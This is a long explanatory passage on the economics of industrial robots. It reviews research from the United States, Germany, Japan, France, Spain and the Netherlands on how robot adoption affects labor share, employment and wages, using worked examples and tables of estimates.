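Vacancies of this kind seem common enough to affect the international rankings. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that an aging population leads to more automation because it creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. They found that countries with aging populations adopted and developed more robots and other automation technologies. Within the United States, local areas that aged faster had more robotics-related activity.

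Aging alone accounts for 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries, according to MIT News. Acemoglu told MIT News that there is a lot of evidence that the relationship is causal, because it is driven by the industries that aging affects most and that have tasks suitable for automation.

Aging still leaves about two-thirds of the variation to be explained by other causes, such as wages, subsidies and the mix of industries. But its role undermines the usual reading of density as a cause of job losses. In an aging country, workers retire first, and companies then install robots. Retirements also raise density before any new robots are installed, because they reduce the number of workers.

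Comparing countries can mislead in either direction. Where retirements leave jobs open, robot density may rise while unemployment is low, and a reader could conclude that robots do not harm workers. Another reader might see the factory workforce shrinking in the same country and conclude that robots pushed people out. To test either claim, researchers need a cause of robot adoption that is unrelated to the local supply of workers, which studies of regional jobs try to find.

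### Measuring lost tasks from the labor share

Researchers can estimate task displacement without counting machines by tracking the labor share, the part of value added paid to workers. This share should fall when robots or software take over workers' tasks.

To see why, suppose each worker in the four-case plant costs $60,000 a year and the plant's value added is $100 million, so the labor share is 60%. Assume wages don't change and value added changes in proportion to the amount of work done.

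| Case | Total pay | Value added | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60.0 million | $100.0 million | 60% |
| Robots | $56.4 million | $100.0 million | 56.4% |
| Robots and growth | $63.6 million | $112.8 million | 56.4% |
| Slump | $42.0 million | $70.0 million | 60% |
| Software | $56.4 million | $100.0 million | 56.4% |

The labor share falls from 60% to 56.4% in all three cases where machines or software took over tasks, and does not change in the slump. This 6% relative decline matches the 60 in every 1,000 workers who lost their tasks. Ranking the cases by robot density puts them in the wrong order.

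The match is this neat only because of the assumptions. In a real slump, firms often keep more workers than they need, and the labor share rises for a while. New tasks for people also raise it, so a fall in the labor share reflects displacement minus reinstatement. If the plant rents its software, the subscription fee may count as a purchased service rather than as part of the plant's value added. If the plant paid $1.6 million a year for the program, value added would be $98.4 million and the labor share 57.3%, so the loss of tasks would look smaller than it was.

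### The test across 49 industries

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the labor share to measure task displacement in the United States. To explain why the labor share changed more in some industries than in others between 1987 and 2016, they compared the changes in 49 industries with three measures of automation: robots, adjusted for each industry's growth; dedicated machinery, meaning equipment built for one purpose; and specialized software. They gave larger industries more weight.

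| Technologies in the comparison | Share of the variation in labor-share changes they explain |
|---|---|
| Robots and software | 33% |
| Dedicated machinery and software | 33% |
| Robots, dedicated machinery and software | 45% |

Adding robots to dedicated machinery and software raises the explained share by 12 percentage points, so those two technologies explain almost three-quarters of what all three explain together. Adding dedicated machinery to robots and software also raises the share by 12 points. The IFR counts neither dedicated machinery nor software, so robot density leaves out both. Every version of the comparison includes software, so it doesn't show how much robots would explain alone.

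The estimate for robots is also the least certain. When the comparison includes all three technologies, the estimated effect is 4.4 times its standard error for software, 3.4 times for dedicated machinery, and 2.2 times for robots, just above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then used falls in industry labor shares to estimate the tasks lost by particular groups of workers. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether people were born in the United States. They assumed that machines take over only routine tasks, and do so at the same rate for all workers within an industry.

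Suppose automation lowers an industry's labor share by 20%. Routine jobs provide 60% of all wages there but 90% of the wages of men without a high school diploma. Those men are 1.5 times as exposed as the average worker, so by this method they lost 30% of their tasks in that industry. If they earn half their wages there and the other half in an industry whose labor share didn't change, they lost 15% of their tasks overall.

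The table below divides workers into fifths by the tasks they lost, measured using only the part of the fall in labor shares that the three technologies predict.

| Fifth of workers | Tasks lost | Change in real hourly wage, 1980–2016 | Change in employment rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks lost | 3.8% | +26.5% | 0.0 |
| Second | 14.0% | +3.2% | −2.2 |
| Third | 19.2% | +5.7% | −0.8 |
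| Fourth | 23.1% | −6.1% | −10.4 |
| Most tasks lost | 27.7% | −12.0% | −18.5 |

Almost all of the people who lost the most tasks were men without a college education. The third group did better than the second, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is very large.

These results are about automation in general and can't isolate the effect of robots on wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the analysis with different definitions of the jobs that machines can take over. After allowing for education, sex and the state of each industry, task displacement explained 49% of the differences in wage growth when they used jobs suited to robots, and 56% when they used jobs suited to software. Many workers fall under both definitions.

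### Objections to the test

The labor share can fall for reasons unrelated to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested six other possible causes one at a time: imported parts, the overall amount of capital, the dominance of large firms, price markups, Chinese competition and the decline of unions. None had a clear effect of its own, and the three technologies still explained between 40% and 46% of the variation.

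With the check on unions, the estimated effect of robots shrank by about a fifth and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the effects of software and dedicated machinery held up. Car making had both many robots and strong unions, and with only 49 industries it is hard to separate the two influences. This is the study's most important weakness as evidence about robots in particular.

Wages in the United States began to diverge by education around 1981, and ITIF (2021) pointed out that unions weakened and low-skilled immigration grew in the same period. The check across industries answers part of this objection, but not the part about immigration.

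The results also depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with existing machines when wages rise. If it is above 1, higher wages lower the labor share even without automation, and the method has to subtract that part before attributing the rest to automation. In the version with the most controls and *λ* at 0.5, task displacement explains 88% of the differences in wage growth if the elasticity is 0.8, 69% if it is 1, and only 29% if it is 1.2. In the last case the estimated effect is not clearly different from zero. Simpler versions are much less sensitive to the elasticity, but nobody can observe it directly.

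A broader objection is that automation has been too slow to have done this much damage. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that studies workers' pay, reports in *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* that software investment grew by 16.3% a year from 1995 to 2002, 6.5% from 2002 to 2007 and 4.2% from 2007 to 2016. Labor productivity growth fell from 3.3% to 2.2% and then 1.3% over the same periods. The mix of occupations changed half as fast after 2000 as it had between 1940 and 1980. Mishel (2022) made the case in a journal article, *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, concluding that there was no basis for calling automation a significant factor since the mid-1990s.

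This evidence is about timing, while the 49-industry test compares industries over the whole period from 1987 to 2016. Both could be right if most displacement happened before 2002. But the figures make it hard to attribute the continued growth of inequality after 2002 to a new wave of machines.

Weak productivity growth is less of a problem for Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument than it seems, because automation can displace workers without adding much to output. Their 2025 paper extends the task model to jobs that pay *rents*, meaning wages above what the same workers could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract or a license. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour and the worker could earn $20 elsewhere. A robot that does the work for $24 saves the firm $3 an hour. But if the $20 wage reflects what the worker would produce elsewhere, the economy now spends $24 on a task that would have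 cost it only $20 of other output, a loss of $4 an hour.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. Automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups, and the loss of these better-paid jobs accounts for about a fifth of that share. The cost savings were worth 3% of total factor productivity, but misdirecting automation at these jobs canceled 60–90% of the gain. In MIT Economics' *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, Acemoglu calls this one possible reason American productivity has grown so little despite so many patents.

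The argument weakens EPI's use of productivity as a sign of automation but doesn't explain why investment in software slowed. A robot bought to avoid a high wage counts the same in density statistics as one that doubles a plant's output, but it brings in far fewer orders to create work for the people it displaced.

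## What happened to jobs in industries and regions that added robots?

In the task model, robots may or may not reduce overall employment. Economists have tried to measure the net effect by comparing industries or regions that added many robots with those that added few.

### Fourteen industries in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels made the first comparison of this kind in *Robots at Work*, which follows 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Over those years, average density rose from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours worked. They tested whether productivity, hours and wages changed more where density rose faster.

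Simply comparing robot adoption with job growth could mislead, because a growing industry may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Economists address this with an *instrument*, something that affects robot adoption but should not affect jobs in any other way. Graetz and Michaels matched the tasks that robots perform, such as welding and painting, to American occupations in 1980. They then calculated the share of each industry's 1980 hours that came from occupations robots could later replace, at least in part. Industries with a high share adopted more robots once robot prices fell.

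In "Robots at Work," Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, which averaged 2%. Additional robots brought smaller gains. Average wages rose and total hours worked did not change significantly, but there was some evidence that low-skilled workers, and to a lesser extent middle-skilled ones, worked fewer hours. They found no significant effect on the labor share, although the task model predicts a decline.

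### Leaving out the schools and farms

Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the ten industries where robots are common, nine in manufacturing plus mining. They left out farming, construction, utilities, and education and research. The table shows their estimates with controls for trade and for the age of the workforce.

| Estimated effect of robots on | All 14 industries | Ten industries that use robots |
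|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | +1.207 | +0.614 |
| Output prices | −0.879 | −0.496 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.682 | +0.617 (not significant) |
| Average wage | +0.049 (not significant) | −0.054 |

The estimates use a ranking of every industry in every country by how much its robot density rose. Each estimate is the predicted difference in productivity growth between the top and bottom of that ranking, in logarithms. An industry ten percentiles higher would have had about 13% more productivity growth over the 14 years by the first estimate, and about 6% more by the second.

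The effect on hours changes sign because the full sample mixes two very different groups. Hours fell by about 16% in manufacturing and mining but rose by about 2% in the other industries. This made-up example has the same averages:

| Industry | Robots added per 1,000 workers | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Car making | 80 | −8% |
| Food | 20 | −15% |
| Textiles | 2 | −25% |
| Construction | 0 | +2% |
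| Education | 0 | +2% |

Across all five industries, higher robot use is associated with falling hours, because factories lost work while schools and builders gained it. Among the three factory industries, though, those with more robots had smaller losses. Textile makers lost the most hours and had hardly any robots, so something else must have caused their decline.

Economists would normally deal with this by allowing each industry its own trend. That isn't possible here because the instrument has the same value for an industry in every country, so an industry's trend couldn't be separated from its potential for robots. The ranking adds to the problem. Only about the top quarter of the list had any sizable change in robots, so a move from the 10th to the 30th percentile may involve almost no machines, yet it counts as much as a move from the 75th to the 95th.

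The +0.617 estimate is weak evidence that robots create jobs. It is 1.7 times its standard error, and it shrinks to 0.055 when Bekhtiar and colleagues also control for changes in output and prices. Industries with many robots seem to have kept more of their workers because they sold more, which is consistent with the productivity effect.

The result also depends on what happened to the industries with few robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that in American manufacturing over the same years, one more robot per thousand workers went with about 0.8% fewer workers. This estimate allows for a separate decline in textiles and paper, which had few robots and lost work to imports and digital media. Without that allowance, the industries that used robots look better by comparison. Bekhtiar and colleagues controlled for imports, which lowered their estimate only from 0.705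 to 0.617, but that control would not capture the effect of digital media on paper and printing.

Restricting the sample also removed the evidence that robots mainly hurt the least skilled workers. The share of hours worked by low-skilled people fell sharply in the full sample but hardly changed in the ten industries. The wage losses in those industries were among middle-skilled workers.

Neither sample can show what happened to jobs in the whole economy. A worker who leaves a car plant for a delivery firm counts as a loss to one industry and a gain to another, and a country's car makers may expand by taking sales from car makers abroad. Regional studies can measure the first kind of spillover because they count jobs in every industry in a place.

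### Measuring a region's exposure to robots

The IFR counts robots by country and industry but not by region, so economists have to predict how many each region received. Acemoglu and Restrepo start with the robots that each industry added per worker, which they call the *adjusted penetration of robots*:

*Aᵢ* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *L* − *g* × *M*₀ / *L*

Here *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the number of robots in the industry at the start and end of the period, *L* is the industry's employment in 1990, and *g* is the growth of its output.

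Suppose an industry had 100,000 workers in 1990, and its robots increased from 1,000 to 3,000 while its output grew by 50%. It added 20 robots per thousand 1990 workers. It would have needed 5 of those just to keep the same number of robots per unit of output, so its adjusted penetration is 15 per thousand.

The subtraction fixes the distortion in base-year density when an industry grows by building copies of its plants. If an industry that starts with 10 robots per thousand workers doubles both its output and its robots, it adds 10 robots per thousand base-year workers and the formula subtracts 10, leaving zero. Factories had few robots in 1993, so the correction makes a real difference only for electronics.

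A region's exposure is the average of these figures, weighted by the share of its workers in each industry:

exposure of region *r* = Σ *s*ᵣᵢ × *Aᵢ*

If 20% of a region's workers are in the industry above and the rest are in services without robots, the region's exposure is 3 robots per thousand workers. With 2% in the industry, exposure is 0.3. The shares come from a base year.

American companies may buy robots in response to domestic conditions that also affect jobs. A car maker under pressure from a union might buy more robots and also move jobs elsewhere, and a recession in Detroit would affect both hiring and investment there. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used European adoption as their instrument. They averaged the adjusted penetration in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics, and combined it with each American region's industry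 mix in 1970. If car makers in all these countries bought robots at the same time as those in Michigan, the likely reason is that robots had become better at making cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its adoption might have little relevance to American firms.

The method assumes that plants in one industry add robots at the same rate wherever they are. It also relies on IFR data in which about 30% of the robots had no industry label. Acemoglu and Restrepo assigned these robots by the usual proportional method, which is likely biased toward car makers. However, they found more robot integrators in regions with higher predicted exposure, which suggests the prediction is at least roughly right.

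### American regions lost jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this measure to the 722 *commuting zones* (areas where most people both live and work) that cover the mainland United States. They compared changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007, stopping before the financial crisis.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot.

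The six lost jobs include some held by people who never worked near a robot. Manufacturing lost the most, especially in routine manual jobs, but construction, retail and personal services shrank too, because people who lost factory pay spent less locally. About three-quarters of those who lost work stopped looking for it, and a quarter stayed unemployed. More people drew retirement and disability benefits, and house prices and rents fell. Income other than wages did not change significantly, perhaps because the owners of firms that gained from robots live elsewhere.

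Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so robots eliminated about one job in 300. A 2017 version of the paper, *Robots and Jobs*, gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

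### German regions replaced the jobs they lost

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method for 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. German firms added an average of 4.6 robots per thousand workers, far more than American firms did. In car making, the increase was more than 100 per thousand.

They found no clear change in total employment. Each additional robot went with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs in other sectors, a net gain of 0.3. To get these numbers, they divided the change in the ratio of jobs to population by the average ratio, 0.28. For manufacturing, the ratio fell by 0.0479 percentage points for each robot added per thousand workers:

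0.000479 ÷ 0.28 × 1,000 ≈ 1.7 jobs

If the regional estimate held for the whole country, robots would account for about 190,000 lost manufacturing jobs over 20 years, roughly a sixth of the sector's total decline.

The estimated net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot is uncertain. Standard errors that allow for links between neighboring districts give a range from a loss of 4 jobs per robot to a gain of more than 4. Standard errors that instead allow for links between districts with similar industries give a range of about −1.9 to +2.5. The American national estimate of −3.3 falls within the first range but not the second. Neither the manufacturing loss nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant at the usual threshold when measured in jobs per robot.

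Nearly all of the job growth outside manufacturing came from business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, while hotels, restaurants and hairdressers hardly gained. Dauth and colleagues suggest that local firms bought more services that complement robots. They also suggest that automation may speed up outsourcing. If so, some of the workers counted in the manufacturing losses could also be counted in the gains elsewhere, because they now work for a contractor.

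The researchers used German social security records to follow individual workers. People already working in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to stay at their original plant if their region was highly exposed to robots, often in a new and better-paid job. Their employers seem to have moved them to other tasks rather than lay them off, perhaps because dismissal is expensive in Germany.

Young people did most of the adjusting, because factories hired fewer of them and they started their careers in services instead. In exposed regions, more of them chose university over vocational training, so Dauth and colleagues think the long-run effect on them could even be positive.

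Average earnings hardly changed, but earnings rose for workers who stayed at their plant and fell significantly for those who had to leave. Robots can therefore make some workers much worse off even when no displacement appears in the employment statistics.

### Japan's cheaper robots went with more jobs

Firms in Japan installed robots earlier than firms elsewhere, and almost all of them came from Japanese makers. Adachi and colleagues studied 1978 to 2017 using robot prices instead of robot adoption in other countries.

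The method compares industries whose robots became cheaper at different rates. The price of welding robots, which car makers use heavily, fell a lot, while the price of assembly robots, which electronics makers mostly buy, hardly changed. The economists calculated a robot price index for each industry based on the mix of robots it used at the start, then compared changes in the index with changes in employment.

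A 1% fall in price went with 1.54% more robots and 0.44% more jobs. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 0.28% more jobs for each 1% increase in robots. At Japan's 2025 density of 452, that would be about six additional jobs per robot:

0.28 × 10,000 ÷ 452 ≈ 6

Output rose as robots became cheaper, which supports the explanation that lower costs allowed manufacturers to expand. In a summary published through RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the economists point to exports of cars and electrical machinery. A small price cut can bring in many more orders from a world market than from domestic consumers alone.

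Regions with more robots also gained jobs. One more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%, while the corresponding American estimate was a 1.6% fall. The gains were in manufacturing, with no clear change in other sectors. Hours per worker fell, so some of the new jobs may have come from sharing the work among more people.

Taken literally, 2.2% of a thousand workers is 22 new jobs for every robot, which is hard to believe as the effect of the robot alone. Converting percentages into jobs per robot is clearly imprecise, since the American −1.6% would be 16 jobs lost, well over twice Acemoglu and Restrepo's own figure. The Japanese result may also include growth that car makers would have had anyway, since their robots were the ones that became cheaper. Adachi and colleagues dropped the car and electrical machinery industries to check this, and the effect on employment stayed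 positive.

An earlier version of the study, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2019), got the opposite result. It used German robot adoption as the instrument, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had used adoption in other European countries. When it counted only articulated robots, the jointed arms designed to replace human labor, the share of people with jobs fell in the Japanese areas most exposed to them. The positive result therefore depends at least partly on the choice of robots and instrument, not only on Japan being different.

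### Comparing the estimates

The regional results can be put in one table, with the Japanese figure converted from percentages.

| Country and period | Jobs counted | Change in jobs per additional robot |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 | All private jobs in the region | −6 |
| United States, 1990–2007 | All private jobs in the country, from a model | −3.3 |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | Manufacturing | −1.7 |
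| Germany, 1994–2014 | Other sectors | +2.0 |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | Total | +0.3 |
| Japan, 1978–2017 | Total | +22 |

The IFR reports robot density per 10,000 workers, so one more robot per thousand workers raises it by 10. In these studies, that increase was associated with fewer jobs in the United States, about the same number in Germany and more in Japan. A rise in density alone is therefore not enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall.

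Averaging the three figures would not be meaningful because they cover different jobs and are based on different instruments. Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit (2022) note that the wider literature on robots and employment also gives mixed results, even among studies that use similar data and methods.

Researchers in Technequality, a European project, studied France, Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Spain. They found that robots were one cause of the decline in manufacturing, and that other sectors seem to have made up for the lost jobs in most of these countries. Labor market institutions may plausibly explain some of the differences. In Germany, robots displaced more workers where unions were weaker. But the Technequality researchers found that the Scandinavian countries adjusted differently from one another despite having similar institutions.

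### The years after 2010

Most of the evidence covers years before the financial crisis. Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their American comparison to 2014 and still found that exposure to robots reduced employment and wages. The German study's data also end in 2014, and the Japanese study's in 2017.

Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated their industry analysis for 2010 to 2015, leaving out the crisis years. Among industries that use robots, the estimated effect on productivity was 0.749, close to the 0.614 of the earlier period but not statistically significant. The effect on hours was +0.587, this time significant, and the effect on wages was close to zero. They consider the results inconclusive. Five years is a short period, and their data on workers' ages were the same for every manufacturing industry, so they could not separate aging from automation as well as before.

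The data in all these studies end when the world had far fewer robots than it does now. Dauth and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 million robots in use around 2015. By 2025 there were 5 million. The newer robots have probably displaced more or fewer workers each than earlier ones did, so the old estimates may not apply to the robots now in use.

### Are these effects of robots or of car making?

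The American results depend heavily on one industry. Differences in the share of workers who make cars account for 67% of the differences in robot exposure between commuting zones. An industry's *Rotemberg weight* measures how much its pattern of adoption contributes to an estimate of this kind, and car making's is between 50% and 90%. If something else hurt car towns after 1990, such as a loss of sales to foreign brands, the estimates could wrongly attribute the damage to robots.

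Acemoglu and Restrepo replied by separating exposure to robots in car making from exposure to robots in all other industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment share by 0.46 percentage points if it was in car making and by 0.37 points if it was in another industry. Both estimates were well over three times their standard errors. Dropping the most exposed 1% of zones, including Detroit, raised the estimated loss from 0.45 points to 0.57.

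This is good evidence that the job losses do not come from car-making towns alone. The evidence on wages is weaker, because the estimated wage effect of robots outside car making was 2.2 times its standard error over the whole period, but only 1.5 times when the economists compared changes within the 1990s and the 2000s separately.

Between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages in the zones that would later be most exposed to robots changed no differently from those elsewhere. A long-running decline in those zones is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a new shock that began in the 1990s remains possible.

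Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether other economic shocks could explain the job losses. Chinese imports mostly affected industries other than those that bought robots, and controlling for them hardly changed the results. Investment in computers, and in capital overall, was associated with the same or better employment and wages, as the task model predicts for machines that don't take over people's tasks. Without a control for the separate decline of textiles, paper and printing, the estimated job loss is about 30% smaller, though still significant.

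European adoption could also have hurt American workers through trade. If robots made foreign cars cheaper, American plants might have lost customers, and the method would wrongly attribute the resulting job losses to robots in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, the countries most advanced in robotics, and got similar results.

The standard errors are a harder problem because regions that depend on car making tend to do well or badly together, even in different states, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. When Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error on their estimate of the percentage fall in manufacturing jobs rose from 0.160 to 0.293, and the estimate was not statistically significant. The main American estimates allow only for links between zones in the same state, so they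 may be less precise than they look.

In Germany, robots displaced manufacturing workers at a similar rate whichever industry bought them, but only robots in car making were accompanied by new service jobs. Dauth and colleagues suggest that the productivity effect was strongest in car making because Germany exports so many cars. A country that automated a less successful industry might therefore lose factory jobs without gaining service jobs. Before robots spread, the German regions later exposed to them were gaining manufacturing jobs faster than other regions, so displacement may be larger than estimated.

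### Regional losses are not national losses

Regional studies compare places with each other, so they can't detect anything that robots do to every place equally. Suppose robots make cars cheaper and buyers across the country spend the savings in restaurants, which adds 2 jobs per thousand workers everywhere. A car region that loses 6 jobs per thousand to robots ends up 4 down, and every other region ends up 2 up. The difference between them is 6, which is all the regional comparison shows. If the car region has a quarter of the country's workers, the country has gained half a job per thousand:

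0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 2 = +0.5

To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which regions trade with each other, so that cheaper goods and higher profits from robots benefit people elsewhere. These benefits reduce the estimated loss from six jobs per robot to 3.3. The regional data do not test this adjustment, which depends on assumptions such as how much money a robot saves and how easily buyers switch between goods from different regions. With large enough savings, the same model would show robots raising employment.

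Migration also makes regions harder to compare. Acemoglu and Restrepo found some evidence that people left exposed zones. The estimated effect was about a quarter as large as the effect on jobs, but it was imprecise. Chopra and Mukherji (2025), in *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, found that low-skilled immigrants in the United States were much more likely than low-skilled natives to respond to robots by moving. This reduced the losses of natives who stayed, whose wages fell 0.07 percentage points less in zones with a typical share of immigrants than in zones with a low share. The people who left presumably competed for work elsewhere, which would shift part of the harm to regions that the method treats as unaffected.

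The opposite doubt applies to the Japanese gains. The RIETI summary suggests that, in a country with a shrinking population, robots might keep workers from leaving for other regions. If so, some of the jobs gained in exposed regions would otherwise have gone to other parts of Japan, and the national effect is smaller than 2.2%.

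## What do records from individual firms add?

The regional estimates assume that every plant in an industry adds robots at the same rate, because the IFR does not record which firms buy them. Economists have since traced robots to individual firms in several European countries. This lets them compare firms that bought robots with their competitors, and sometimes follow the workers at those firms.

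### Finding the firms that bought robots

None of these studies had a complete register of robot owners, so the economists looked for evidence of robot ownership in other kinds of records, each of which misses some firms.

| Record | How it identifies an adopter | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data | The firm imported goods under the code for industrial robots | Robots made at home or bought through a foreign maker's local subsidiary, and small purchases within the EU |
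| Supplier lists | The firm is a client of a robot supplier | Clients of suppliers that shared no list |
| Surveys | The firm says that it uses robots | Firms outside the sample and, often, the number of robots |
| Tax and subsidy files | The firm claimed a tax break or grant for a robot | Firms that were not eligible or did not claim, and purchases outside the scheme's dates |

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, combined all four for France and found 598 manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Only 275 of them appear in the customs data. French firms had to itemize their imports from the rest of the EU only if these came to at least €460,000 a year, about the price of four or five robots, so a workshop that imported two robots from Germany and little else would be missing from those records.

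Customs data identified 275 adopters and the supplier and tax files identified 290, but at most about 90 firms were on both lists. If the lists were independent samples of the same population, that overlap would imply at least 890 adopters in France. The true number could be lower, because the tax break was only for small and medium firms and the lists partly cover different buyers.

In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) identified Dutch robot adopters from trade records alone. They counted a firm as an adopter once its robot imports since 2009 passed about €2,500, the median in their data. That is far less than the price of an industrial arm, so some adopters may have imported only a small device or a part. Other cutoffs gave similar results. A firm that bought all its robots before 2009 counted as a non-adopter.

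The Dutch data include 218 firms that adopted robots. The IFR reports a stock of about 14,000 robots in Dutch manufacturing in 2020, which is about 65 per adopter. The economists consider this average reasonable because adopters tend to be large, but it could also be that high because many robots were in firms that the trade records missed.

In Spain, an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers asks every four years whether they use robots. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used it in *Robots and Firms* to follow firms from 1990 to 2016. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* points out that the survey does not record how many robots a firm has, so a workshop with one robot arm is recorded the same way as a car plant with a thousand. Of the 644 firms that started using robots, 177 later said they had stopped, and another 70 switched back and forth. Some of these firms may have scrapped their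 robots, while others may have answered inconsistently.

Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, used customs records to identify Danish firms that adopted robots. These firms spent an average of $311,000 on robot machinery, and 70.6% of them bought it in only one year. Buying in a single year makes it easier to compare a firm before and after adoption, but it also means that annual installations in a small industry can depend on a few firms' one-time projects.

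### Firms that adopt robots usually grow

The three studies with comparable estimates all found that adopters produced more and employed more people than similar firms without robots, while a smaller share of their income or costs went to labor.

| | France, 2010–2015 | Spain, 1990–2016 | Netherlands, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters in the sample | 598 of 55,390 firms | 644 of 4,446 firms | 218 of 46,914 firms |
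| Output | +20% | +20–25% | +15% |
| Employment | +10.9% | about +10% | +4.3% |
| Labor share, percentage points | −4.3 | −5 to −7 | −4.6 |

The French and Dutch employment figures measure hours worked, and the Spanish figure measures the number of workers. The Spanish labor share is labor's share of the value of production, not of value added. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger French firms more weight, the gain in hours halved to 5.4%, so the biggest adopters seem to have grown less.

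Firms choose whether to buy robots, and those that do are often already successful. In Spain, larger firms, more productive firms and exporters were more likely to adopt them. Firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50% from 1998 to 2016, while firms that never adopted them cut theirs by more than 20%.

To separate the effect of robots from that of being a strong firm, Koch and colleagues compared each firm with itself before adoption. They also gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in sales, productivity, exports and other traits. With these adjustments, they estimated an employment gain of about 10% within four years, a small part of the raw gap. The method can't account for things the survey doesn't record, such as a large new contract that led a firm both to hire people and to buy robots.

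Studies that define automation more broadly also find employment growth. Cette and colleagues cite research on French firms from 1994 to 2015 in which employment rose after automation, even among low-skilled industrial workers. That research used investment in equipment as a proxy for automation, so it included some machines that don't automate any work.

### Their competitors shrink

A firm that adopts robots can grow because its customers buy more, which is the productivity effect, or because it takes customers from other firms. To measure the second effect, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much each French firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters. When adopters' share of a firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%.

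Spanish firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rose from zero to half. The French estimate implies a similar loss, about 12.5%, for the same change. Dutch firms lost 6% of their hours when robot adoption by their competitors rose by one standard deviation.

The French economists then added up the gains and losses. Adopters had 20% of manufacturing employment, and the average worker's firm faced adoption by competitors of 15.6 percentage points:

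adopters' own growth: 0.035 × 20% = +0.7%

losses to competition: −0.250 × 15.6% = −3.9%

total: −3.2%

Manufacturing employment was therefore about 3.2% lower than it would have been without the robots, although the average firm that adopted them grew. Other versions of the calculation give losses between 1.2% and 4.1%. A direct comparison of industries gives a loss of 2.6%, but that estimate is only 1.6 times its standard error. Every method gives a loss, but its size is uncertain.

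Every firm that adopts robots can grow while employment across its industry falls. In a hypothetical industry, ten firms have 1,000 workers each and no robots. Two of them buy 50 robots each, and each robot takes over the work of three people. Those two firms cut their prices, win orders and hire for other tasks, while the other eight lose customers.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Change | Robot density after |
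|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adopters | 2,000 | 2,200 | +10% | 455 |
| Eight competitors | 8,000 | 7,600 | −5% | 0 |
| Whole industry | 10,000 | 9,800 | −2% | 102 |

The robots took over the work of 300 people, but the adopters hired 500 for other tasks, a net gain of 200 workers. Their competitors lost 400. A study that compared the two groups would find that employment growth was 15 percentage points higher at the adopters. That could look like a large employment gain from robots, although the industry lost 200 jobs.

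If the eight competitors were abroad, the adopters' country would gain 200 jobs and the losses would appear in another country's statistics.

### Who gains and loses inside the firm

The Dutch records also link firms to their employees. The economists called workers "directly affected" if robots could do their main tasks, and identified them in three ways: by routine blue-collar jobs, by occupations that match robot applications such as welding, and by low education.

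Under the first definition, which covers about 11% of workers in Dutch industry, hourly wages fell by about 5% for directly affected workers after their employer adopted robots and rose by about 3.5% for everyone else. When the economists followed the same people over time, the changes shrank to about −1% and +1.5%, and the loss was no longer clearly different from zero. Much of the original gap existed because firms that adopted robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do.

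At a Dutch firm that adopted robots, the average existing employee worked about 2% fewer hours. The firm's total hours rose by 4.3%, so the growth must have come from new hires. Few existing workers lost their jobs, perhaps because Dutch law makes dismissal difficult.

Robots at one firm also affected workers at others. When adoption by competitors rose by one standard deviation, hourly wages at firms without robots rose by about 3% for workers outside the directly affected group. Acemoglu and colleagues think adopters were competing to hire these workers. At the same firms, directly affected workers' incomes were about 4.6% lower relative to their colleagues'. A welder can therefore lose income because of robots even in a factory with a robot density of zero.

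Findings on production workers differ. Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2021) found that Danish firms that adopted robots laid off production workers and hired tech workers. According to Koch and colleagues, Humlum attributes a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of employment since 1990 to robots. In their own Spanish data, both low-skilled and high-skilled workers gained, and mass layoffs did not clearly increase.

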